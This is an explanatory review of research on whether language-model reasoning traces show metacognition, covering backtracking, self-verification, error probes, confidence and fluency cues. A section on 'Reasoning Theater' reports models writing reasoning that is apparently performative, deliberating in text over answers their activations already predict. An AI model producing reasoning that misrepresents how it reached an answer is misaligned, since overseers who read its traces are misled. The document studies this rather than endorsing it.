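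The model switched answers in 32% of cases, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points, but a relative difference is more plausible. When the model switched, its new answer was right 52% of the time, so a difference of 34 points would put its accuracy in the other cases at about 18%, which is worse than guessing. A relative difference would put it at about 39%.

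In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with the 25% expected by chance. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, it first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm".

This shows that a network can revise an answer without imitating the way people express doubt, but not that the network monitors itself. The first few passes may favour an option only because it resembles the question, and later passes may add better information that outweighs this resemblance, without the network detecting an error. The comparison also doesn't establish that switching improves accuracy, since the questions on which the model switched may differ from the rest.

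### Why a useless "wait" could still be metacognitive

Monitoring can work well even when control achieves little. A model might reliably detect errors that it cannot repair. It would then backtrack mostly in failed attempts, so backtracking would be associated with low accuracy, as it is in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's maths data.

Re-checking can be worthwhile even if it mostly confirms the first answer. If a model re-checks answers that each have a 10% chance of being wrong, even perfect checks will confirm nine out of ten. Whether this is too much checking depends on how much compute a check takes and how valuable a correction is. Re-checking is evidence of metacognition if the model does it more often for these answers than for answers with a 1% chance of being wrong. Kang and colleagues found some evidence that models don't do this, since they re-checked their answers more on easy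 problem sets than on hard ones. But the first answer came later in the trace on hard problems, which may have left less room for re-checking.

Backtracking can improve answers without being metacognitive, because a model that re-checks every answer can become more accurate without any information about which ones are wrong.

Low usefulness does weaken the case in one respect. Reward can tie backtracking to a signal of error only if well-timed backtracks correct more answers than badly timed ones. Re-checks after the first answer correct so few answers that training on outcome reward would do little to improve their timing. Backtracks made before the model settles on an answer are more promising, because they can change the outcome often enough for training to reward good timing.

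## Self-verification and whether a check can detect an error

The words "let me check" don't guarantee a real check, which has to meet three conditions:

1. it could come out negative,
2. it does so more often when there is an error than when there isn't, and
3. its result changes what the model does next.

A model that follows every "let me check" with "that's correct" fails the first condition. A model that rejects 30% of answers at random meets the first condition but fails the second. In the invented train-ticket trace, a model would fail the third condition if it redid the subtraction, got 816, and still answered 619.50 euros.

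### When re-checking helps

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability *p*. A check then flags a share *h* of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and a share *f* of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). The model redoes every flagged problem and gets it right with probability *r*. If these rates are the same for all problems, re-checking changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*)*hr* − *pf*(1 − *r*)

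The first term represents wrong answers that the check catches and the redo corrects. The second represents right answers that the check wrongly flags and the redo makes wrong. The table shows the calculation for two checks on a model with *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7.

| Out of 1,000 problems | *h* = 0.6, *f* = 0.05 | *h* = *f* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 42 | 21 |
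| Right answers flagged | 45 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Right answers spoiled | 13.5 | 81 |
| Change in accuracy | +2.85 points | −6 points |

The second check flags right and wrong answers equally often, so it isn't a real check. When *h* equals *f*, the formula reduces to *h*(*r* − *p*), which is negative whenever a redo is less reliable than a first try. In general, re-checking raises accuracy only if

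*h* / *f* > *p*(1 − *r*) / ((1 − *p*)*r*)

A model that is usually right needs a check that flags wrong answers much more often than right ones. In the example, the check has to flag wrong answers about 3.9 times as often. If the model were right 99% of the time and its redo accuracy were still 70%, the ratio would have to be above 42.

Repeating the check has limited value. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the accuracy after any number of rounds and shows that it converges to a fixed level. If the rates in the table stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach 96.6% with the first check and fall to 70%, the accuracy of the redo, with the second.

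The least realistic assumption is that a retry works equally well on problems the model got wrong and problems it got right. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B retry maths problems on which it had scored 60%. Retrying only the wrong answers, as a perfect check would, raised the score by one point, while retrying every answer lowered it by three. These figures imply that a retry repaired about one wrong answer in 40 and spoiled about one right answer in 15. Even perfect error detection barely helped this model, because it could rarely repair its errors. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) accordingly treats the rates of repairing and spoiling answers separately.

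Models correct their errors much more easily with outside help. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a system that flags wrong molecular formulas and gives the model a reference value for each. The system caught 82% of the errors, and the model then fixed 97% of those. Given these rates, an equation like the one above predicts a drop in the error rate from 22% to 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. The rates came from the same runs, so the match mainly shows that the reported figures are consistent, rather than testing the equation's ability to predict new results.

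### Lenient checks

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured hits and false alarms directly. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered about 7,200 trivia questions without a chain of thought, judged each answer, and then answered again. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. The model's judgment meets all three conditions for a real check, but it is lenient and misses about two-thirds of the errors.

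Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. By these rates, Gemma had just endorsed more than a third of the wrong answers it changed, so some of the gain came from the request to answer again rather than from the check.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) also reports leniency in models that judge their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model misjudged its answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

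In those experiments, the researchers asked for a verdict, but *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines checks that four reasoning models made unprompted, including checks of intermediate results. GPT-5 classified 85–95% of these checks as only confirming what the model already had. The share of errors that the checks caught is unknown, because nobody counted the errors they missed.

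They also tried to remove useless checks. They built a store of a model's past checks and whether each had found an error. When the model began a check that resembled unproductive ones, they inserted a short instruction to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy. So the kind of step under review predicts fairly well whether a check will find an error. That is close to what Shea's feeling of reliability would track in people, but here the prediction came from matching text, without access to the model's activations.

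### Signals of error in the activations

A model that can detect an error must have something in its activations that differs between right and wrong work. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found an early example of such a difference in models they trained from scratch on synthetic word problems with error-free solutions. Each step of a solution defines a quantity, and the most common mistake is to start computing one before working out the quantities it depends on. Right after the model wrote a quantity's name, a probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether the model was ready to compute it. But when the model had made this mistake, the probe detected it only about 60% of the time.

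The probe's 99% accuracy is an average over every quantity in a problem, including many that the model would never have chosen wrongly, so it can be high even when the probe misses many real errors. The 60% figure is the share of real errors the probe detects, which is what matters for self-verification.

Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can write something its own activations mark as wrong because it has to consider many quantities at once before writing a name, and can concentrate on the one it chose only afterwards. Kumaran and colleagues offer a similar account of Gemma, which they compare to a person who can't recall a fact but recognises that a suggested answer is wrong. The confidence Gemma stated after answering predicted which of its wrong answers it would reject (0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), while the probability it had given the answer's tokens did not (0.48). The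 later evaluation thus seems to use information that the token probabilities lack.

Ye and colleagues also had the model return to the end of the previous sentence and try again whenever their probe detected a mistake. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy from 78% to 80%. Training from the start on solutions that contained mistakes followed by corrections raised it to 95%. Lightweight fine-tuning on such solutions, after error-free training, brought no significant gain. Ordinary training was therefore almost enough to give these models a detectable signal of error, but they needed much more to learn to correct their errors.

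Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied the question in real reasoning traces. They split the traces of six open reasoning models at words like "wait" and "alternatively", had another model judge each intermediate answer, and trained probes on the activations at the end of each piece to predict whether that answer was correct. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Most probes scored above 0.7, and the best scored over 0.9 on AIME problems. Many of the probes needed only a weighted sum of the activations.

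The probes transferred well between some sets of maths problems but less well between maths and logic. For a small Llama-based model, a probe trained on grade-school maths scored 0.80 on competition maths and 0.56 on logic puzzles. The second score is barely above chance, so this probe doesn't detect a general signal that an answer is wrong.

These scores come from comparing answers to different problems, so a probe could do well by detecting hard problems. Yuan and colleagues therefore sampled five traces per problem and compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for right ones, so the signal partly reflects the attempt and not only the problem. In Qwen2.5-14B the difference was small. In the one reasoning model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, wrong traces scored slightly lower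 than right ones, though only 14 problems had both kinds of trace.

A second result suggests that problem difficulty explains much of the probes' success. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 across problems for Qwen2.5-3B. But when they used the probe to pick the best of 12 attempts at each problem, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random pick and 88% for a perfect selector. If the probe could separate good and bad attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95, it should have come much closer to 88%.

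Error is also decodable in larger models. In Qwen2.5-72B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.977 in cross-validation on 100 problems. But the comparison of attempts at the same problem only covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether large models carry more information about the attempt itself or only about the problem. Probes can also predict whether the final answer will be correct before the model has written it, which strengthens the concern that they may be detecting the problem's difficulty rather than an error in the attempt.

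### A check that researchers could switch off

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, looked for the parts of a network that perform a check. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with the recipe DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The model learned to write its attempts in a fixed format. With 28 as the target, it would write "40 + 14 - 20 = 54 - 20 = 34 (not 28)", and it marked a success with "(this works)". The verdict is easy to study because it always comes at the same place.

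The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 attended substantially to the target number in the prompt when an attempt succeeded. Switching off three of these made the model reject nearly all its correct solutions and keep searching.

This is probably the clearest case of a real check in a reasoning model. Its result depends on whether the attempt hit the target, and that result determines whether the search continues. Within Countdown, it nearly meets the working definition of procedural metacognition. However, the check only compares two numbers in the text, so it requires no self-specific cue.

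The model had solved all 300 test cases, so switching off the three heads showed that they are needed to recognise a success, but didn't test whether they are needed to notice a failure. With the heads off, the model may write "not" by default when it can't find a match.

Self-verification proved harder to disable in a more general model. Lee and colleagues switched off 351 of the 1,920 attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model usually rejected the correct solution at first, then wrote something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works". Other parts of the model can apparently also perform the check. Most reasoning problems also don't state the answer in the prompt, so a model checking its work on them must rely on something other than a comparison with a given target.

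### The self-correction blind spot

If models carry signals of error, they should be good at catching their own mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that ordinary language models often aren't, even when they can catch the same mistake elsewhere. Tsui placed an error, such as "The answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. The blind spot is the share of corrections that disappears in the second case:

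blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages and 28% of those in its own response, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, so their failures must have had another cause.

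Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In four common sets of instruction data, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, although most of the tests were about mathematics and almost none of the traces were.

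Appending "Wait" to the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with reasoning mode off rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. But every response in the test contained an error, so the experiment measured hits but not false alarms, and it could not distinguish a model that detects errors from one that rejects whatever precedes "Wait".

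Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar comparison on nine models, including Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They planted a false claim in each model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they repeated the claim as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. This raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate on maths rose from 53% to 93%.

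The effect was again weaker for reasoning models. One of the two, gpt-oss-20B, already rejected 77% of the claims and didn't improve significantly. Part of the effect came from presenting the claim as a separate item, whatever its label. Models that didn't reject the claim often worked out the right answer anyway, so a model may have detected an error even if it doesn't mention it.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models can recover from errors without explicitly correcting them. They inserted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into traces on grade-school problems. Three models distilled from R1 explicitly corrected fewer than 6% of these errors. In 55–78% of cases, the trace reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right.

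Models recovered from their *own* errors far less often. Phan and colleagues found such recoveries in at most 1.9% of all problems, but the four models they tested recovered from roughly 5–11% of the grade-school traces that had ended in a wrong conclusion. Tsui obtained a similar figure with a different method. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when they saw them in a user's message.

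The blind spot for planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how often models miss real ones. Planted errors are usually ones the model would never have written, whereas its own errors were plausible enough for it to produce. Gemma, too, was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by Kumaran and colleagues than its own. However, both low figures count only errors that remained at the end of a response, so they exclude any that the model caught along the way.

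### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but don't fully use this information. They stopped a small model as soon as the probe estimated at least a 90% chance that an intermediate answer was right. This cut tokens by 19%, with accuracy at 88.6%. A threshold of 85% cut tokens by 24%, with accuracy at 88.2%.

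The model could have stopped sooner, but it was fine-tuned to imitate R1's traces, not to save tokens, so it might have used the signal to decide how to continue without ever using it to stop. A probe that detected only easy problems would also save tokens by stopping early on those, so the saving doesn't prove that the probe detects whether individual answers are correct.

Yuan and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that their probe's signal is diagnostic rather than causal, because they tried four times to raise accuracy with it and failed. But raising accuracy requires repairing errors as well as detecting them, and when retrying, the model rarely repaired its errors.

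Kumaran and colleagues tested more directly whether Gemma uses the information that probes can read from its activations. They blanked out the answer Gemma was judging, which almost completely destroyed its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Then they restored the original activations one position at a time. Restoring them at the line break just after the answer brought back about 74% of the ability. Restoring them at two later positions brought back none of it, even though probes could predict Gemma's verdict from the activations there.

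A model may use activations even if erasing them has no effect. Erasing Gemma's activations at the line break, with everything else intact, had no effect on its verdicts. But in some middle layers, erasing the activations at both the line break and the answer's last token impaired its judgement more than erasing those at the last token alone. The two positions seem to carry the same signal, so either can substitute for the other.

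Gemma gave these verdicts because the prompt asked for them. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that reasoning models have learned to backtrack in response to the same kind of signal. Testing this requires changing the signal within a reasoning trace and counting how often the model backtracks.

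## Uncertainty, difficulty and fluency as signals behind backtracking

If an internal signal makes reasoning models backtrack, it could track at least four different things:

- **Chance of error** is the probability that the answer the model has just reached is wrong.
- **Difficulty** is how often attempts at the problem fail. It is the same for a good attempt as for a bad one.
- **Conflict** is competition between candidate answers, for instance when two methods give different results.
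- **Fluency** is the ease with which the reasoning runs, wherever it leads.

A hard problem tends to make reasoning halting, suggest several answers and produce errors. If models backtrack more on hard problems, they could therefore be responding to the difficulty itself, the halting reasoning, the competing answers or the errors. However, any one of these can occur without any other.

| Pair | A case that separates them |
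|---|---|
| Chance of error and difficulty | A model solves a hard equation and confirms the solution by substituting it back. The problem is hard, but the answer is almost certainly right. |
| Chance of error and conflict | A model has learned the wrong date for a battle, and no other date competes with it. |
| Chance of error and fluency | Asked how many months have 28 days, a model easily answers "one". All twelve do. |
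| Difficulty and conflict | Counting the r's in "strawberry" is easy, but a first guess of two may compete with a count of three. |
| Difficulty and fluency | "Wot iz sevn pluss too?" is an easy sum in awkward text. |
| Conflict and fluency | Two smoothly written calculations of the group's train fare end in 612 and 619.50 euros. |

The working definition of procedural metacognition requires a signal that varies with the quality of the model's own processing. An estimate of the chance of error would meet this requirement most directly, while difficulty alone would not meet it. Conflict and fluency are indirect cues that sometimes mislead, but people seem to rely on such cues, so a model shouldn't fail the definition just because it uses them.

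### How people use fluency

Early researchers assumed that people have direct access to the state of their own minds. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) describes this view, in which a monitoring mechanism might detect an error and produce a feeling of error. In the 1990s, psychologists largely abandoned such models in favour of the cue-utilisation view, the cue-based account behind Asher Koriat's experiments. The cues include speed, familiarity and clarity. People's feeling of knowing an answer depends partly on how familiar the words of the question are, and their feeling of having seen something before depends on how easily they perceive it.

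These cues work because they usually correlate with the truth. People perceive familiar things more easily, and answers they know come to mind faster. But an experimenter can change this ease without changing what the person knows. Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel showed people words in large or small print. They expected to remember the large words better, but size made little difference to recall. In another experiment, cited by Fernández Velasco and Loev, people took a recognition test while their seat sometimes vibrated, too weakly to notice, as an item appeared. The vibration made them more likely to say they had seen the item before, whether or not they had.

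The feeling of rightness also depends on fluency. Valerie Thompson and colleagues asked people for the first answer that came to mind and how right it felt, then gave them unlimited time to reconsider, much as a model can reconsider after proposing an answer. People reconsidered less when the first answer had come quickly, so a wrong answer such as 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem can go unchecked.

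People also fail to re-check their answers to trick questions, and this may be because they monitor their thinking by fluency, or how easily an answer comes to mind. The same failure in a model is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't monitor itself.

### Candidate counterparts in a model

Each of the four signals has at least one plausible counterpart in a language model, but all of them have weaknesses.

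| Signal | Possible counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | The output of a correctness probe, or verbalised confidence | A probe may read difficulty, and verbalised confidence may track something other than correctness |
| Difficulty | A probe's prediction before the trace begins | It says nothing about how this attempt went |
| Conflict | The gap between the two most probable answers | It misses answers the model hasn't considered |
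| Fluency | The probabilities of the tokens in the trace, or the number of tokens before the first answer | Both depend on wording and on how much work the problem needs |

Entropy could reflect conflict, low fluency or both, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found no consistent relationship between entropy and changes of strategy.

Fluency is the hardest to translate. In people it is largely a matter of speed, but a standard transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so it has no slow tokens in that sense. The usual substitute is perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text:

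perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave each one. If four tokens each have a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of the four has a probability of 10% instead, the perplexity rises to 1.92.

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a text makes sense. In an example from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. When Ren and colleagues' small model wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times, the repeated lines probably had very low perplexity, although the reasoning had broken down. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds that perplexity reflects both confidence and correctness, so a model that gets more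 tokens wrong can still have lower perplexity.

A fluency cue of this kind could be self-specific, because text that is predictable to one model may be unpredictable to another. But it would work badly on a model's own errors, because a model mostly writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its mistakes will often register as fluent. This could explain why Gemma tends to reject wrong answers more readily when researchers supplied them than when it produced them itself. Another, simpler explanation is that a model that makes an error often lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

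### Confidence when difficulty stays the same

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tried to separate a model's chance of error from the difficulty of the task. They borrowed their method from research on perception in animals. In one task, a model had to decide which of two patches in an image had the higher contrast. They recorded the raw score, or logit, that the model gave each answer and took the difference:

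LD = score of A − score of B

If these are the only two options, a difference of 2 means that the model gives A a probability of 88% and B 12%.

For each level of contrast, the researchers made many images that differed only in irrelevant details, such as random noise. Among images with the same contrast, the model was right more often when the difference in scores was larger. This held in three non-reasoning models and in Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model. The difference therefore helped predict whether a particular answer was right, beyond what the difficulty set by the researchers could predict.

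Wrong answers provided a stricter test. As the contrast increased, the difference in scores grew for right answers but usually shrank for wrong ones. A signal that reflected only difficulty would grow for both. We would expect the difference to shrink for wrong answers if the model weighs noisy evidence, because noise in an easy image will rarely shift the evidence enough to strongly favour the wrong answer.

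The same pattern appeared when models judged which of two cities had the larger population, although Qwen2.5-VL 7B got only 61.8% of these comparisons right. For questions about objects in blurred scenes, the difference still predicted correctness, but it no longer shrank for wrong answers as the image got clearer. Kumaran and colleagues don't treat this as a failure of the signal, because nobody knows how blur should affect the evidence a model uses for such questions.

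Qwen could also use its confidence to decide whether to answer. The researchers told it to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The difference in scores predicted its choice better than the contrast did. Of the answers it gave, 99.95% were right, but it withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those were also right. Its monitoring was good enough to identify answers that were very likely to be right, but its control was far more cautious than the 60% threshold required.

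These results show that difficulty and chance of error can diverge inside a model. They don't separate chance of error from conflict, because with two options the gap between the answers measures both. Two images with equal contrast may also differ in difficulty for this particular model. And the tasks involved very little of the step-by-step reasoning in which backtracking occurs.

### What verbalised confidence tracks

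Researchers often measure a model's confidence by asking for it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether the reply is really an estimate of being right. Models answered a question and stated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well confidence predicted each outcome:

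gap = AUROC for keeping the answer − AUROC for being right

For example, if confidence separates kept from withheld answers with an AUROC of 0.80 and right from wrong ones with 0.64, the gap is +0.16. The average gap for verbalised confidence was also +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence scale. The average for confidence calculated from token probabilities was close to zero. In four reasoning models, the gap for verbalised confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

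A gap like this could arise even if verbalised confidence only estimated correctness. If the model withheld every answer whose estimate fell below a threshold, the estimate would predict withholding perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of verbalised confidence that token probabilities could predict. In non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). This suggests that verbalised confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to keep its answer, largely independently of whether the answer is correct.

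The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. Immediately after the model had answered, and before any mention of withholding, a probe predicted whether it would later keep the answer with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes used almost perpendicular directions in activation space. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) presents evidence that models store a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieve it when asked, and that this signal doesn't merely reflect token probabilities.

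Token probabilities usually predict correctness better than verbalised confidence does, according to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025). But they work less well at the end of a long trace, where the model has often settled on an answer and gives it a probability near 100%. In the reasoning models Kumaran studied, verbalised confidence was the better predictor in four of seven comparisons.

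Readiness to stand by an answer is thus a fifth candidate for what triggers backtracking. It would be a natural trigger, since reopening an answer is a way of not committing to it. However, it would meet the working definition only to the extent that it tracks the quality of the reasoning, and it seems to track it weakly. Experiments like Cheng and colleagues', which use a direction built from verbalised confidence, may change this readiness as well as the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Kumaran leaves open which cues models use to produce verbalised confidence and suggests looking for counterparts of fluency.

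### Turning points and confidence in *Reasoning Theater*

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured confidence and backtracking in the same traces. They used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level science. At successive points in each trace, the researchers tried to read off the model's final answer in three ways:

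- A probe predicted the answer from the activations of all the tokens so far.
- In forced answering, they cut the trace short and made the model answer at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if there was no clear sign of one.

On R1's MMLU traces, the probe was right about 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A simpler probe that used only one token's activations was right 32% of the time, not far above chance. The information about the answer was evidently spread across the trace.

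The probe and forced answering were often accurate from the beginning of an MMLU trace, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model writes as if it were still working out an answer that its activations already predict. They measured performativity as the difference between the slopes of Gemini's and the probe's accuracy over the trace. If the probe's accuracy rose from 85% to 95% and Gemini's from 35% to 95%, the slopes would be 0.1 and 0.6, and the performativity would be 0.5.

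| Model and questions | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answering compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. The performativity measure compares rates of improvement, so it would be zero even if the probe stayed far ahead of Gemini by a constant amount. The researchers also instructed Gemini to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which probably lowered its accuracy at the start of traces and so raised the measured performativity.

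The more important result for backtracking concerns turning points, the steps where Gemini marked the model as backtracking, having a sudden realisation or reconsidering something. A trace counted as confident if the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability at every step. For R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 traces qualified.

| Turning points per step, MMLU | Confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
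| R1, all turning points | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| R1, backtracks only | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| GPT-OSS, all turning points | 0.053 | 0.096 |
| GPT-OSS, backtracks only | 0.007 | 0.016 |

Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the difference in the table is only a factor of about two. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that roughly 85% of its turning points were in the less confident traces, but those traces also contained about 70% of all its steps.

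The result also follows partly from how the comparison is set up. The probe predicts the model's final answer, so its confidence will rarely stay above 90% throughout a trace in which the model switches answers. Confident traces probably also come from easier questions. The finding is therefore compatible with a signal of difficulty, conflict or chance of error. It is also compatible with the pattern explanation if easy questions contain fewer of the features that prompt "wait".

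In one trace, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in its answer stayed above 90%. In another, on a question about Python, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for an answer that was right only in an older version. R1 then considered the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe switched to the right answer at about the same time.

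If changes in confidence trigger backtracking, they should come before it. Boppana and colleagues looked for turning points within ten steps of a 20% shift in the probe's leading answer. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points seemed to come before shifts instead, as if writing about a change of mind helped to produce it. The results changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of the shift. They provide little support for a simple sequence in which confidence falls and the model then writes "wait", though they don't rule out a connection between confidence and backtracking.

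### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

Hwang and colleagues tracked the probability of the right answer by cutting each trace at successive points and making the model answer. They call a "wait" before the sharpest jump in this probability a "rethink" and one after it a "recall".

The recall "waits" are evidence against the idea that a high chance of error triggers every "wait". By the time the model writes "wait, but let me double-check", it already gives the right answer a much higher probability if asked. These "waits" look more like a habit of checking a finished answer.

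Rethink "waits" may be better timed in models fine-tuned on more examples. Hwang and colleagues compared two models fine-tuned from the same Qwen base. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model learned from about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B from about 1,000. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits", but those in the DeepSeek model were about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer.

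Perhaps a model can learn to copy the word "wait" from a thousand examples but needs many more to learn when to use it. This would match the early burst of backtracking phrases that Ren and colleagues saw in training. But the s1.1 model is also weaker at mathematics, so its "waits" might lead to fewer breakthroughs even if they came at equally good moments. Hwang and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and that testing the role of a "wait" would require intervening on individual instances.

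### When the result contradicts a first guess

The best evidence about conflict comes from *The First Impression Problem*, which proposes that a model forms a quick guess when it reads a question and keeps reflecting if its reasoning then leads to a different answer. To measure the guess, the researchers made each model skip its reasoning and answer immediately, 64 times per question. They then split the questions in half by how far these guesses were from the answer the model reached by reasoning.

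Traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with more conflict. This held for R1, QwQ-32B and a smaller distilled model on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems. The researchers argued that difficulty couldn't explain the difference, because the models took about equally many tokens to reach their first answer regardless of conflict. This supports their argument but isn't conclusive, since a problem can be error-prone without needing a long solution. For numerical answers, the measure of conflict also depends on the size of the numbers. If a model's guesses on AIME problems are mostly small, problems with large answers will automatically seem to have more conflict.

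In some of these tasks, a conflict between a model's guess and its reasoned answer is a poor sign that the reasoned answer is wrong. On letter counting in Chinese, R1's guesses were right 55.8% of the time and its reasoned answers 99.2%, so when the two disagreed, the reasoned answer was right at least 98% of the time. A model that re-checks because of such a conflict is questioning a very reliable calculation on the basis of an unreliable guess. In the "strawberry" example, R1 spelled out the word, correctly counted three r's, and then wrote that it might be making a mistake.

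Two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 tested whether conflict causes the extra reflection. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer. This cut the text it wrote after that point by 31% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy and some gains. Shorter traces alone are weak evidence, because a model that can't see the question has less to re-check. But the deletion also reduced the effect of conflict. On letter counting, high-conflict traces were 31.5% longer than low-conflict ones when the question stayed in the prompt, and 15.2% longer when it was deleted.

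In the other experiment, the researchers changed the guess itself. They took 500 words whose letter counts the model had guessed well. For each word, they fine-tuned the model on 50 statements of a wrong count, then asked it to count the letters. For another 500 words that it had guessed badly, they trained it on the correct count instead. For comparison, they trained the model on statements about other words.

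| Training | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong counts for other words | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Wrong count for the tested word | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Correct counts for other words | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Correct count for the tested word | 412.1 | 76.6% |

This is some of the strongest evidence that reflection depends on the state of the particular model. When the researchers changed what the model had learned about the answer, its traces became 28% longer or 31% shorter, even though the question and its difficulty for people stayed the same. If the model were only imitating human writers by backtracking where they would hesitate, the change should have had little effect.

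However, this isn't conclusive evidence of an internal signal. The false count may have appeared in the trace, so the model could have been responding to a contradiction that any reader could see. The training also changed accuracy, so the model may have been responding to a higher chance of error rather than to the conflict itself. Finally, the researchers measured the length of the whole trace in this experiment, so some of the extra text may have come before the first answer.

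### Very few experiments vary fluency

At least one experiment on conflict holds the question fixed. There seems to be no comparable experiment on fluency, which would make the same reasoning easier or harder to process and count how often a model backtracks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) lists processing fluency among the heuristics that can distort measures of metacognition, though fluency is hard to control for. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a task that varies the difficulty of questions while keeping their other features constant.

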